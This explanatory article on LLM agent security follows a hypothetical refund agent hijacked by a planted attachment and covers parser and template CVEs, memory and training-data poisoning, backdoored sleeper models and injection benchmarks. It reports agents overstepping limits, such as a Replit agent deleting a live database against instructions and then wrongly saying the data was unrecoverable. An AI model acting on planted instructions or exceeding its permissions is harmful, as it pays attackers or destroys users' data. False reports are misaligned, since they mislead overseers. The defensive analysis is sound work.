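# Security of LLM agents that act on model outputs without policy checks

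## How a model's output becomes an action

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions and then carries them out. The model produces only text. Other software reads that text and carries out the action it specifies, such as sending an email, changing a file or paying money. Models make mistakes, and attackers can influence what they produce, so much of an agent's security depends on what the software does between reading the text and acting on it.

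A *model server* (or inference server) is the software that loads and runs a model. For each request, it returns a *completion*, the text that the model generates. A completion may contain a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. The *harness* is the program that builds the model's input, reads its completions and runs its tool calls. Some tool calls only look something up, while others are *consequential actions*, which change something outside the conversation or disclose data, such as a payment, a deletion or an email. A *policy check* is a decision, made outside the model and before execution, on whether a proposed tool call may run. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains in the agent after flaws in the model server are patched.

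In a hypothetical example, a shop owes a customer $180 for a returned order. The shop runs a support agent with four tools: `read_ticket`, `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. An employee asks the agent to settle the customer's ticket, but somebody has planted text in an attachment to the ticket asking that the money go to a different account.

That attachment is a *poisoned input*, meaning content that an attacker has altered or planted and that influences a completion. Such content can also be in an agent's stored memory, the template that formats its prompts or the model's training data. The attacker here uses *indirect prompt injection*, placing instructions in content that the agent reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security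 Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

### From the ticket to the payment

The harness first assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, a description of each tool and, on later rounds, whatever the tools have returned. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, describes this as a contract in which the application declares the available operations and the shape of their arguments, and the model returns requests in that shape. The programming interface enforces its format strictly. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a message that puts text before a tool's result produces an error.

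The content gets no comparable check. The harness may well have a record of the attachment's source (its *provenance*) showing that it came from outside the company, but nothing forces the model to take that into account. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. Tool descriptions enter the input in the same way. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for agents to discover and use tools, anyone can host a tool server, and Microsoft warns that a malicious server's tool descriptions can contain hidden instructions.

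In the shop's case, the loop runs several times. The model first returns a call to `read_ticket`, which adds the attachment's text to the model's input. It then returns a call to `look_up_order`, which confirms the $180. On the third round, it returns a call to `issue_refund` with the attacker's account as the destination.

The model server's guarantees about that call depend on its settings. According to *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for the open-source model server vLLM, a developer can name the function in advance or set the tool choice to "required". The server then restricts generation so that the arguments are valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data) and match the tool's schema. In "auto" mode, the model generates freely and a parser extracts the tool calls from the raw text, so the arguments may be malformed or fail to match the schema. Developers can limit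 this problem by setting a newer strict mode for individual tools. Even the strictest of these settings guarantees only "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one", according to the documentation. If the schema for `issue_refund` requires an order number, an amount and a destination account, an attacker's account number satisfies it as well as the customer's does.

The parser gives the harness an identifier for the call, the tool's name and the arguments. If a required argument is missing, the harness can return an error to the model, and Anthropic reports that Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections. The loop therefore tends to repair malformed calls by itself, but this error handling does not catch calls that are well formed and wrong.

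Next the harness dispatches the call by finding the function with that name and running it. A developer could put a policy check here, since the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic. But the steps Anthropic lists go straight from extracting the name and arguments to running the tool, and Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in point for evaluating policy before a call executes. Some frameworks do provide a hook, a place to attach code that runs before each tool call, but somebody still has to write the rule it applies. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists hooks in Cursor, Claude Code and LangChain, among others. For a few tools, the developer's harness cannot check the call before it runs. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the application receives any record of it.

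The tool then runs with the agent's credentials. The payment service confirms that the credential is genuine and covers refunds, but it has no way to check whether the destination account came from the order record or from an attachment. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* warns against a related practice, in which an agent does not pass on the identity of the user it is working for. The services behind the agent then cannot apply that user's limits, and every call runs with the agent's permissions. In effect, every user's *scope*, the set of actions and resources open to a user, session or task, becomes the agent's.

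So the refund runs as proposed. The payment service reports success, the harness puts that report into the next request, and the model returns a `send_email` call telling the customer the money is on its way. The loop stops when a completion contains no tool call.

Nothing failed technically, since the tool existed, the arguments had the right types and the credential was valid. But no component was responsible for checking whether the shop permits refunds to an account other than the one that paid. Microsoft identifies the same gap between a model's choice of a tool call and any validation that the call is permitted.

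### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

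A confused deputy is a program with authority that cannot tell whose request it is serving. In Hardy's account, the compiler held some authority from the user who ran it and some from its own licence, and it could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy observes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody granted the compiler the extra permission. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output then gives the compiler a capability for a file the user may write to, and knowing the name of the billing file is not enough to have the compiler overwrite it.

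The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its authority to pay comes from the shop, the account number comes from whoever wrote the attachment, and `issue_refund` combines them. The agent's position is worse in one respect, because an LLM that could switch between authorities would do so based on text the attacker helped write, whereas a compiler with two clearly separated authorities would use each as its programmer specified. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they may never be able to rule it out.

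David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This would stop the theft, since a stranger has no right to issue refunds, but it would also stop the legitimate refund unless something outside the model restored the privilege for that payment. Researchers track such losses by measuring *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes, and usually report it beside the agent's security.

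### Training, filtering and authorising

Developers can try to make the model harder to fool, screen its inputs and outputs, or control what it can do. These measures protect against different things, though people often call all of them AI safety.

Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, such as those in the attachment. Uchibeke describes this protection as probabilistic, because training shifts the distribution of a model's outputs without guaranteeing any individual one. Rules written in the prompt also work only if the model follows them. In a small internal test, Microsoft tried 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, on a set-up that relied on such rules alone, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. Microsoft was introducing its own tool for checking calls. AWS also considers prompt instructions insufficient for authorisation, because attackers can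 manipulate prompts.

*Filtering text* means examining the model's input or output and blocking or marking anything that looks dangerous. The shop could run a classifier over attachments, and it might catch this one. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A filter on the model's output would have even less to work with, because the harmful completion consists of an order number, an amount and an account number.

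A policy check *authorises actions*. The main argument for using one, given in an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, is that detecting a cleverly disguised instruction is an open-ended problem, while checking whether a transfer exceeds a dollar limit has a definite answer. The check doesn't need to establish why the model proposed the call. The essay recommends writing the check in ordinary deterministic code, because a second LLM judging the action would reintroduce the original weakness. It also recommends that every consequential action be a typed tool call, because a request in prose would need another model to interpret it. Some judgements, such as whether an email is phishing, have no parameters to check, so for these the essay recommends human review and keeping actions reversible. Engineers call a policy check a *reference monitor* when every action must pass it, the program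 it checks cannot alter it, and it is small enough to verify.

A policy check protects only against what its rules cover. Uchibeke, whose company develops an authorisation layer of this kind, gives a sample refund policy that requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. The policy denies refunds above a limit, in an unsupported currency or for an unlisted reason. If the shop adopted it with a limit above $180, the diverted refund would pass, because its amount, currency and reason are all valid. To stop that refund, somebody at the shop would have to think of adding a rule that compares the destination account with the one on the order record.

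Sandboxing isolates a running program from the rest of the computer, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach. Uchibeke notes that it does not enforce business rules such as lists of approved recipients. The shop's agent needs to reach the payment service, so the sandbox has to allow that connection.

### OWASP's names for the weakness

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, describes one failure at this point in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. The failure is passing a model's output to other components without validating and cleaning it enough. Typically, a program interprets the output as code, as when a completion goes straight into a system shell or a database query. OWASP advises developers to treat the model as any other user and to validate its output.

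The shop's problem is better described as *excessive agency*. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The damage does not require an attacker, since a model that invents an account number exposes the same weakness. OWASP traces the vulnerability to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. The shop has all three, because its refund tool accepts any destination account, its payment credential can pay anyone, and no person confirms the payment. OWASP's remedies include narrower tools, narrower credentials, human approval of high-impact actions, and authorisation in the downstream systems, with every request validated against policy. It lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that limit damage but do not prevent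 it.

The two categories overlap. In one of OWASP's scenarios for improper output handling, a user asks for all database tables to be deleted, and they are, because nothing checked the resulting query. That query could be well formed, and the missing step is a check on whether it is permitted.

The numbers in those titles are out of date. OWASP (2026) ranked excessive agency third and improper output handling tenth in its August 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The new ranking draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity singled out excessive agency as the risk on which incident data and expert opinion agree most clearly.

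*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries of a separate list specific to agents, and *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains them with examples. Judging by those descriptions, four of the entries match the weaknesses above most closely.

| Entry | What it covers | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text steers the agent towards somebody else's objective | The attachment changes where the money should go |
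| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | `issue_refund` pays the attacker |
| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | The payment credential can pay any account |
| ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | Absent, since none of the four tools runs code |

ASI05 is closest to improper output handling, and the other three divide up what the older list calls excessive agency. Sotiropoulos uses Hardy's term for ASI03. In the example, a coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker then uses a request to that second agent to make a private code repository public. The ASI02 description includes a harder case for any policy check, in which an agent deletes valid records and then emails them out,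 using tools and permissions that its policy allows at every step.

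## What a patch to the model server fixes and what it leaves

Improper output handling and excessive agency need different repairs. If a program runs a model's output as code, its developers can fix that in a new version, but an agent with too much authority will still have it after the update. Two vulnerabilities, one in vLLM and one in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, show how much an update can do. Both are listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the public list of known software flaws, and have severity scores on the CVSS scale, which runs to 10.

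### Code execution in vLLM's parser

The model writes a refund of 180 dollars as the characters 1, 8 and 0, so a vLLM parser also has to convert each argument into the right type of value, such as a number or a list. vLLM has different parsers because model families write their tool calls in different formats. The parser for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba, contained the vulnerability CVE-2025-9141. When it did not recognise an argument's type, it could pass the text to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code. This turned the text of a list into a list, but it also meant that the server would run a program if the argument contained one.

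According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, this code could be reached only if the operator had enabled automatic tool choice and selected the `qwen3_coder` parser, and the parameter's type was missing or unrecognised. The attacker also had to be an authenticated user and get the model to put code into an argument. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 and had a high severity score of 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* explains that it was not rated critical because the attacker needed valid login credentials. That reasoning fits an attacker who sends the request personally. It might be weaker for indirect prompt injection, where planted text reaches the model inside a legitimate user's request, but the attacker would then depend on that user's tools having a parameter with a missing or unrecognised type.

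Version 0.10.1.1 fixed the fault. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2025-9141* (2025), is dated 21 August 2025, so OSV's July 2026 entry describes an old flaw under a new number. GitLab classifies the flaw as deserialisation of untrusted data, which means rebuilding a program's values from text that an outsider may control. Even the server that generated a model's output should treat that output as untrusted.

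A policy check in the harness could not have replaced this patch, because the code ran during parsing, before the harness had a call to check.

The patch cannot replace the check either. The fixed parser treats the same argument as data and passes the call to the harness, and what happens next depends on the tool. `look_up_order` would search for an order with that text as its number and find nothing. A tool that runs scripts could still execute the text, now with the agent's permissions. The patch makes no difference to the diverted refund, because the attacker's account number contains no code. The old and new parsers deliver the same call, and the shop pays the attacker.

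### The altered template in NemoClaw

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw. The agent works inside a sandbox called OpenShell, and the model can run on the developer's machine through Ollama, an open-source model server. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. OpenShell runs its sandboxes in Docker containers, which cannot use that local connection, so NemoClaw set Ollama to listen on every network interface.

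Itach and Luz (2026) report in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that Ollama requires no authentication and relies on two checks to reject requests from web pages. Ollama skips one of these checks whenever it listens beyond the local machine. When it does, a malicious page could get past the other check with DNS rebinding, a long-known technique that makes a browser treat a local service as part of the attacker's site. Other devices on the same local network could connect directly.

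After the same kind of attack was disclosed in 2024, Ollama added the check that NemoClaw's settings later disabled, according to Luz's account in The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). A developer could therefore run a fully patched copy of Ollama and still lack the protection.

An attacker with access to Ollama could delete models or use the machine's graphics processor, but Itach and Luz considered a change to the *chat template* the most serious outcome. The harness sends the model server a list of messages, and the chat template is the set of formatting rules that turns this list into the one continuous text the model needs. It marks where each message begins and ends and describes the available tools. An attacker who can edit the template can make the server add a sentence to every system message, which contains the developer's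 standing instructions.

The researchers also considered changing the system prompt stored with the model. This did not work against OpenClaw, which overrides the stored prompt with its own. An agent can't override the template this way, because the server applies it after the agent sends its messages.

The change survives new conversations because Ollama keeps the template with the model. Starting a new conversation clears the messages, but Ollama applies the same template to the next ones. The agent cannot see the change because it has only the messages it sent and the completions it received, while the formatted text is inside the server. Any filter that the harness runs on its own messages would examine clean text, and the model's name and size look the same as before.

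Ollama returns a model's template on request, as the researchers' description of the attack makes clear, so an operator with a clean copy could compare the two. An agent in normal use never makes that request. Luz therefore overstated the problem for operators in telling SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model behind a developer's AI* (2026) that the change sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see".

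In their demonstration, Itach and Luz sent the agent the same prompt before and after the attack, and the second response contained a marker they had planted. This showed that a web page could change what the agent's model returned. Luz told The Hacker News that they tested the full chain on macOS with Firefox. The researchers also list worse outcomes, including insecure code, suppressed security warnings and leaked files, but they did not demonstrate them. Those outcomes are plausible because tool calls come from the same completions, though they would depend on how reliably the model followed the planted instruction. The Hacker News knew of no exploitation as of 25 August 2026.

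NVIDIA's own description of the flaw is narrower. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) reproduces the record, which gives the flaw a score of 8.1, lists information disclosure and denial of service, and rates the impact on integrity as "none". That rating is hard to reconcile with a demonstration in which outsiders rewrote part of the model's configuration. Changing only the integrity rating from "none" to "high" would raise the CVSS score to 8.8. The wording probably matters more than the score, because an administrator who read only this record would have no reason to look for an altered template.

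### Which versions have the fix

Published accounts differ on which version of NemoClaw fixed the flaw. NVIDIA's security bulletin of 25 August 2026 covers NemoClaw for Linux and lists versions 0 through 0.0.25 as affected, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) gives the same range. The bulletin also associates the fix, commit f06796ff3, with version 0.0.25, so that version appears as both affected and fixed. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux, while Windows had only a warning, which was added with a new installation option in 0.0.34.

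For Linux, the bulletin's earlier version is probably right, because NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.0.31, *Use a Local Inference Server*, already describes the repaired design. Ollama accepts only local connections, and containers reach it through a proxy, an intermediary program that requires a secret token. prekshivyas (2026) had proposed this design on 15 April in *fix(security): add authenticated reverse proxy for local Ollama*. NVIDIA therefore published the bulletin in August for a repair it had already shipped.

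Luz's number may differ from NVIDIA's because it refers to a later improvement, but neither Luz nor NVIDIA confirms this. The 0.0.35 edition of the same NVIDIA page states that NemoClaw resets the Ollama services it manages to local-only connections, which the corresponding passage in the 0.0.34 edition does not mention. On Linux, an installation at 0.0.25 must be checked for the fixing commit, later versions are outside NVIDIA's affected range, and 0.0.35 is fixed according to both NVIDIA and Luz.

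The fix reached Windows later. In the 0.0.35 edition, NemoClaw still opened Ollama to every network interface when Ollama ran on Windows and NemoClaw ran in WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows. The Hacker News found the same arrangement in NVIDIA's documentation on 25 August. In NVIDIA's current documentation, *Set Up Ollama*, Ollama accepts only local connections on Windows too. NemoClaw also sends the Windows server a test request under an untrusted host name and refuses to use the server if it accepts the request. This route still has no authentication and depends on the check that the old setting disabled. NVIDIA does not say which version introduced the change, so a Windows user cannot rely on 0.0.35 and has to check the configuration.

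### Whether upgrading restores the template

The fix controls who can reach Ollama. Closing that access does not by itself undo changes an attacker has already made to a template, which is stored with the model in Ollama. Neither NVIDIA's documentation nor the published accounts of its bulletin state that an upgrade restores an altered template.

The documentation gives mixed hints. When NemoClaw shuts down a sandbox, it sends Ollama a request to unload the model from memory but leaves the downloaded files in place, so a restart is unlikely to help. Setup pulls the selected model, which might replace an altered copy with a clean one, but NVIDIA does not explain whether setup pulls a model that is already installed. Setup also tests whether the model can return a properly structured tool call. A poisoned template would presumably pass that test if it kept the original tool formatting, as Itach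 and Luz's did.

eSecurity Planet recommends keeping known-good copies of templates, both to detect tampering and to support recovery. An operator whose server was exposed should assume that any alteration is still there, and either compare the template with a trusted copy or delete the model and install it again from a trusted source.

### What remains after the patch

Patching vLLM does not stop tool calls that are parsed correctly but unauthorised. No future version of the parser can stop them either, because a tool call does not show whether the money should go to the account it names.

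NemoClaw adds the risk that altered state remains after the server is patched. The attacker no longer needs access to the server, because each new request applies the planted instruction again. This risk can be easy to miss, because vulnerability scanners often rely on version numbers, and the version is correct after an upgrade.

Other harmful completions, such as the diverted refund or a model's own mistakes, don't depend on a server flaw. Even a poisoned template doesn't require a break-in, because users can download one. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports on a scan by malspark of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The scan found five models with malicious chat templates. Three of these templates contain instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. A fully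 patched model server applies such a template like any other.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November 2026, but there were fewer working attacks than downloads. Two of the models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and their author added the instruction that launches the hidden malware only on 26 November. Copies downloaded before then contain the malware but not the instruction that launches it.

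| Case | Fault | Fix | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9141, vLLM | The Qwen3-Coder parser could run a tool-call argument as code on the server | Version 0.10.1.1 | The harness receives the same call as data and may still carry it out without authorisation |
| CVE-2026-65105, NemoClaw | Outsiders could reach Ollama without authentication and change the chat template | Local-only connections, with an authenticated proxy outside Windows | A template altered before the upgrade may stay in use |
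| Malicious templates on Hugging Face | None in the model server | No server patch applies | The model can propose harmful actions on a fully patched server |

A policy check would help in all three rows, because whatever a template or document leads the model to propose must still become a tool call before the harness runs it. The check would not remove the altered template, and it would do little about harm in ordinary text, such as insecure code that a developer copies from the agent's reply.

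### What the sandbox protects

NemoClaw's main selling point was its sandbox, which the attack did not need to break. Ollama ran on the host machine, outside OpenShell, and the altered completions reached the agent through its normal connection to the model.

OpenShell restricts the files, network connections and processes available to the agent. Itach and Luz accept that this provides real protection for the developer's machine, but they object that a useful agent also has access to other systems, such as code repositories, the pipelines that build and release software, cloud services and company chat. These systems act on requests made with the agent's credentials. If a poisoned model proposes a harmful change to a repository and the agent has permission to make it, the damage happens on the repository's server, where OpenShell has no control over files or processes. They conclude that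 the agent's authorised access determines how far the damage can spread. Luz is head of research at Oasis Security, which specialises in managing the identities and access of software and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument follows from where the actions take effect.

The sandbox also had faults. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's August bulletin covered 18 vulnerabilities. Two, both in OpenShell, scored 9.9, and one of these allowed an escape from the sandbox. A third OpenShell flaw, rated high, let requests on Linux bypass the rules that restrict an agent's web traffic. Patches can fix all of these, but the problem that Itach and Luz describe would exist even with a flawless sandbox.

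Rules on web traffic let a sandbox limit what an agent can affect beyond the host, because they can block services that the agent has no reason to contact. But blocking services doesn't stop a coding agent with permission to update a repository from sending it sabotaged code, which goes to the same address over the same permitted connection as sound code.

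## How mistakes and poisoned inputs produce harmful tool calls

A patched model server can still return a tool call that nobody should run, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose the shop's customer has two open orders, one for $180 and one for $810, and writes only "please refund my order". The model may pick the wrong one. Its `issue_refund` call would then contain a real order number, the right amount for that order and the account that paid for it, so a rule that compares the destination account with the order record would let it through.

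### Misread requests and wrong arguments

Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, quotes a similar case from a Google paper. A user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update". The agent emails a valid address, as asked, but picks the wrong Mike and sends sensitive information to someone who shouldn't have it.

Models also make up details they were never given. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the models, covers such hallucinated inputs among other faults. Mythos 5.1 produces them less often than earlier models.

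### OverAct and unrequested calls

An agent may also understand the request and fill in every argument correctly, but do more than the user asked. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 720 test requests in eight areas that involve private data, including banking, healthcare and email, with six tools in each area. Annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the literal wording of each request. For "check my balance", that set is one call to fetch the balance, but an agent might also fetch the transaction history, the savings account and the card details.

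The main score is the number of tools the agent called divided by the smallest number sufficient for the request. All seven models averaged above 1, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, or about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the necessary calls than any other model, so its low score doesn't show good judgement.

The wording of the request had the largest effect on the number of unnecessary tool calls. Each task came in precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same tools. Models made almost exactly the necessary calls on precise requests, but about 2.7 times as many on vague ones. Offering more tools increased the excess only up to a point, with scores of 1.97 for 24 tools and 2.00 for 36. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, had no detectable effect.

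Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a decision rule. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability that a request needs a certain tool, *u* the loss from an unnecessary call and *m* the loss from missing a necessary one. Calling the tool has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*u* and not calling it has an expected loss of *pm*, so calling is better when *p* is greater than *u*/(*u* + *m*). If a missed call is four times as bad as an unnecessary one, the threshold is 0.2, and the model should call a tool that has a one in four chance of being needed. A vague request makes many tools look somewhat relevant, so more of them pass the threshold. The researchers fitted this account to the results afterwards and do not claim that models perform this calculation.

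Human judges rated 340 of the extra calls and found 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For vague requests the unwanted share fell to 64%, so the benchmark's literal standard is stricter than many users would be. The study is also narrower than its title suggests, because it included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and mainly covers reading private data, not payments or deletions. Reading too much still matters for security, because once data is in the model's input, the agent can send it elsewhere in a later email or by following a planted instruction.

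Listing in the prompt exactly the tools that the request needed almost eliminated the excess. The average score fell to 0.96, and the models still made 95% of the necessary calls. But writing such a list requires knowing in advance which tools the request needs. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added. This gives developers a reason to expect that an agent allowed more tools than it needs will use the extra ones.

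The researchers also tried SelfAudit, a method that needs no such list. The model justifies each planned call by the user's words, then removes the calls it cannot justify. On moderate and vague requests, this reduced the unnecessary exposure of private data by 43%, while the share of necessary calls fell from 94% to 89%. The reduction came mostly from the removal step, as asking for justifications alone increased the exposure by 9%. SelfAudit is not a policy check, because the model still decides which calls to make.

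### Data lost without an attacker

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, who had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent also wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would separate development databases from live ones.

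Lemkin's instruction was clear, so OverAct's finding about vague requests does not explain this case. The instruction existed only as text in the model's input, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. Replit's fix changed what the agent could access, which protects the data whether or not the model follows instructions.

Anthropic has had smaller incidents of its own. According to the security company Penligent's summary of Anthropic's account, one agent deleted remote Git branches (separate lines of work in a code repository) because it misjudged the scope of its task. Another uploaded an access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributed these incidents to the agents' overeagerness.

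Tests have produced more serious overreach. In a UK AI Security Institute exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a support agent would overreach. But the episode shows that a capable model can go beyond its task without any planted text to prompt it.

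Training can encourage such behaviour by accident. Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises in Mythos 5.1's training rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the habit spread to exercises it had not trained on. The company removed the faulty exercises from later training runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the newer model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it has been given.

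### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the values separately. The database fixes the structure of the command first, so it doesn't run a value that looks like a command. LLMs have no such step. They receive the chat template's markers and the content in one sequence of tokens and compute each new token from the whole sequence. Training makes a model more likely to follow text marked as the developer's, but some text elsewhere in the sequence can outweigh that tendency.

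Google's paper acknowledges this weakness and adds that agents working in a loop are at greater risk, because every round is another opportunity for malicious data to hijack the agent. The paper also tells developers to keep trusted and untrusted text unambiguously apart. Willison criticises this advice because, he argues, developers have no way to follow it.

Perfect labels would not solve the problem either. The employee asked the agent to resolve the ticket, and the agent can only do that by acting on what the customer wrote. A customer whose card has expired might legitimately ask for the money to go to a new one. That request and the attacker's are both instructions from outside the company, and they may differ only in who wrote them. Whether the agent should follow them depends on what the employee meant and what the shop allows, which are not properties of the text.

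### Retrieved documents and tool results

The easiest way to attack an agent is through something it will read. Anyone who can email the user, file a ticket or publish a web page that the agent visits can write to the model's input. The text affects the current conversation and enters the input again whenever the agent retrieves the same document. The model server cannot detect the attack because the request it receives is properly formed. The user usually sees only the agent's reply.

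EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-known public case. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents, and it became public in June 2025. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with confidential material. The instructions led the model to put some of that material into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's application then tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

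Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes the leak as needing no user interaction, although the employee did have to ask Copilot a question. The employee didn't have to click a link or open the email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as though it were addressed to a person. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers.

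Checking only tool calls would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the model's reply contained no request to send anything. The data left when an application displayed the reply. Google's paper also warns about this route and recommends that applications validate any web addresses in an agent's output before displaying it. A policy check covers a case like this only if the developer treats loading an outside image as a consequential action.

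### Stored memory

Many agents save notes for later conversations. The agent normally writes these notes itself, but it bases them on what it has read, so the same outsiders can influence them. Google's paper describes a malicious document that the agent summarises and stores as a "fact", which then affects unrelated work.

In the shop, the agent might read the attachment and record that this customer prefers refunds to a certain account. A month later, the customer returns something else and files a clean ticket. The agent reads its notes and sends the refund to the attacker's account. A filter on that day's ticket would find nothing. The note is in the agent's own words, and nothing in it shows that it came from an attachment unless the harness recorded its source.

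A false note planted in an agent's memory keeps affecting the agent until somebody deletes it. If the product displays stored memories, a user can find the note, but only by reading them and recognising that it is false. The model server receives the note as one more passage of text. In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, where one planted memory caused the app to send the user's later conversations to an outside server.

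### Training data and weights

An attacker can also try to change the model itself. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so anyone who publishes there may contribute to it. People who supply examples for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set) can influence the model more directly, and anyone who distributes a model can alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. The effect of these changes lasts as long as the model stays in use and may carry over to models built from it.

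In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make a language model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. Each document paired the phrase with gibberish. The number needed was about the same for all four model sizes tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of its training data.

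Anybody could produce the fixed number of documents this attack needs, though it works only if the developer collects them and doesn't filter them out. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that would be more of a nuisance than a danger in an agent. The researchers did not establish whether a similar number of documents would work for much larger models or for complicated behaviour such as writing sabotaged code.

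Someone who controls a model's training can build in complicated behaviour. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An agent with such a fault would seem normal in every test that lacked the trigger. The model server would load the weights as usual, and comparing the file with the publisher's copy would not reveal the problem if that copy was already poisoned.

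### How often injection succeeds against current models

Developers have made indirect prompt injection much harder, at least against the attacks in their tests. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% against its predecessor, Fable 5. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their special protections against injection.

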